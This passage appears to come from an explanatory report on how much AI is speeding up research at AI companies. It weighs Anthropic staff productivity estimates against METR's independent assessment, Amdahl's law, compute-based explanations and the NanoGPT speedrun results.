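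After watching OpenAI's model solve one open problem after another, Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He grants that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Finding a proof takes almost nothing but thought, so p in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that faster thinking speeds up, is close to 1. A new training method may be a simple idea, but researchers have to train a model with it to find out whether it works.

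### Measured speed-ups at AI companies

The benefits of AI look smaller when the measurement covers more of the research process. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

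The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that its models' scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers for the assessment.

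Amdahl's law can reconcile the 12 with the 2. If AI makes a share p of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, a twofold speed-up overall requires

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/12) = 2, so p ≈ 0.55.

Doing the same 55% of the work infinitely fast would raise the total only to 2.2.

This takes the staff estimates at face value, but METR considers them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also had reason for doubt from its own 2025 trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the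 trial still shows that people can misjudge how much time they saved.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also use a great deal of compute on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

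(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If compute for experiments stayed on its previous trend, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate of progress. If compute were also twice what that trend implied, it would speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.45 ≈ 1.4 by itself, and labour would need to be only twice as productive. How much of the speedup to attribute to each is partly a matter of accounting, though, because a company whose researchers have AI help has more reason to buy chips for their experiments.

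The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a later addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), offers an explanation in which AI systems doing research play little part. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale training of reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-time gain a year later. This would fit METR's finding, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that the acceleration was only 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers.

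Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster too. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know by how much. The result still surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

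The index also covers well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than most research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI that it completes much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap grew between June and October.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a cleaner test of AI working alone. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that fail. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%,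 while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot can fill baskets quickly at first without getting nearer to the top of the tree. The contest fits this comparison, since the AI models started after people had already made the easy improvements. But stronger models have come out since METR's test, and even slightly more capable models may find many improvements that people had overlooked.

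METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's researchers said AI mostly assists them for now, but METR saw signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. If AI already speeds up about half of the work, making it faster at that half will add little. A much larger gain would require AI to take over more of the rest, including deciding which experiments are worth running.
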